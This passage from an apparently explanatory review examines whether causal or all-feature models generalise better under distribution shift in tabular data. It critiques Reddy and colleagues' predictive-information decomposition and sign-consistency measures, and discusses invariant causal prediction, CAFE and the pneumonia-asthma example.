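$$\text{using } x \text{ alone: } 1 + s^2 v, \qquad \text{using all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2 v.$$

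When s is still 1, the model trained on all features has the lower error. When s is −1, its error is 1 + 4v, against 1 + v for the model trained on x alone. The two errors are equal at s = 1/2. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but r appears in the equation for y just as x does, so their simulation compares a stable feature with an unstable one.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt wrote that their results do not contradict the theory, whose assumptions they considered unlikely to hold in data like theirs. Machlanski and colleagues agree that a table rarely contains every cause of the label.

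### Measuring the effect of hidden confounders

*When Shift Happens*, the paper by Reddy and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, list its first author as Abbavaram and repeat the preprint's accuracy figures. The paper blames hidden confounders for the advantage of using all features, and supports this with a measure called *predictive information*. This is the mutual information I(Y; Ŷ), the amount by which knowing the prediction Ŷ reduces uncertainty about the label Y. With E for the environment and φ for the features a model extracts, it equals

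$$I(\varphi;Y\mid E) - \tfrac12 I(\varphi;E\mid Y) + \tfrac12 I(Y;E) + \tfrac12 I(\varphi;E) - \tfrac12 I(Y;E\mid \varphi) - I(\varphi;Y\mid \hat Y).$$

The first term, *conditional informativeness*, measures how well the features predict the label within each environment. The four middle terms describe differences between environments, and I(Y; E | φ) is *concept shift*, a change in how the label relates to the features. The last term, the *residual*, is information in the features that the prediction does not use.

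Reddy and colleagues state that when a hidden confounder affects both the features and the label, the middle terms cancel if the features are all causes or all effects of the label. Prediction would then depend only on learning each environment's relations well and using them fully. They take this as a reason to prefer environment-specific models to invariant ones.

The cancellation does not hold in general. Suppose a policy applies in one of two equally large regions. Everyone under the policy has a certain feature and nobody else does, and the outcome occurs when a person has both the feature and the policy. The feature then gives 1 bit of information across the two regions, predicting the outcome perfectly, but gives no information within either region. The simplified formula gives 0 bits. The proof relies on a causal graph for the size of each term, but a graph shows only which variables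 can be related, not how strongly. However, the middle terms were close to zero in many cases on the real datasets.

A second measure, *sign consistency*, is how often a term moves in the helpful direction when a larger feature set replaces a smaller one. The published values are consistent with 36 comparisons per method, which would be three pairs of feature sets, each compared in source and target, on six datasets.

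| Method | Conditional informativeness rises | Concept shift falls |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| IRM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Group DRO | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| V-REx | 0.64 | 0.89 |

XGBoost has the highest accuracy and consistency for conditional informativeness, which Reddy and colleagues present as support for their theory. But IRM has higher consistency than the neural network, even though its target accuracy with all features is 8 points lower. The paper describes the measure as counting cases where accuracy improves, but the formal definition does not include accuracy. A high value is also partly guaranteed, because adding columns to a table can't reduce the information it contains about the label within an environment.

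Seven of the preprint's eight published estimates of concept shift lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but concept shift cannot exceed 1 bit because a label with two values carries at most 1 bit of information. Predictive information would also not penalize a shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses because, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier that always gives the wrong answer gets the maximum score.

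Hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation, because tables of personal data always omit some causes. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a companion paper by Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), also attributes many shifts in real tabular data to hidden confounders. It reports that boosted trees handle these shifts better than methods designed for out-of-distribution data. The simulations support the explanation better than these measurements do.

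### Causal and invariant features in practice

For tabular data, discarding the columns that experts do not consider causes of the outcome is a poor way to prepare a model for a new population, because it usually lowers accuracy in both the new population and the source population.

Nastl and Hardt's experiments include only one direct test of *invariant* features, so they do not settle whether such features would do better. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction, an algorithm that looks for sets of features that predict the label equally well in every source environment. It selected features in only one of six tasks, unemployment, where models trained on those features alone did worse than models trained on the arguably causal set.

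Experts use domain knowledge to judge whether a feature is causal, but a developer has to compare environments to judge whether it is invariant. In ASSISTments, the skill being tested is a causal feature, yet models did better in new schools without it. Employer insurance does not cause income, but including it helped models in New England. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved student results much more in Tennessee than in California.

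A developer with data from several source environments can fit the same model in each and check whether the relations between features and label agree. Only half of the 16 tasks had enough source environments for methods that depend on such comparisons. The check also has to cover a whole set of features, because the relation between a feature such as birthplace and the label can vary across environments but become stable once education is included. A set that passes may still fail in a target environment unlike any of the sources.

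Some results favour causal information. In one example from *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a causally constrained model had higher error on the source data but lower error after the correlations among the features changed. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features from existing ones, guided by an approximate causal structure. On census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its source performance when the state or the year changed. In two of three such shifts, a system guided by correlations did worse than using the raw columns. CAFE uses causal structure to favour some features, not to exclude the others, so its results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's.

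*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) tested a rule-learning method on Nastl and Hardt's source and target data. The method selected more causal features than its ordinary counterpart, with similar accuracy. A developer who wants a model based on causes for reasons other than accuracy, such as explaining its decisions, may therefore lose little accuracy by using one.

Causal knowledge may be most useful when a developer knows what will change. Nastl and Hardt cite a 1990s model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia, to find those whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of death in the data because hospitals sent them to intensive care. This relation held across hospitals with the same policy, so comparing them would not have exposed the danger of sending these patients home. A developer who knew that intensive care lowered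 the risk could have predicted that the lower risk would disappear for patients treated at home.
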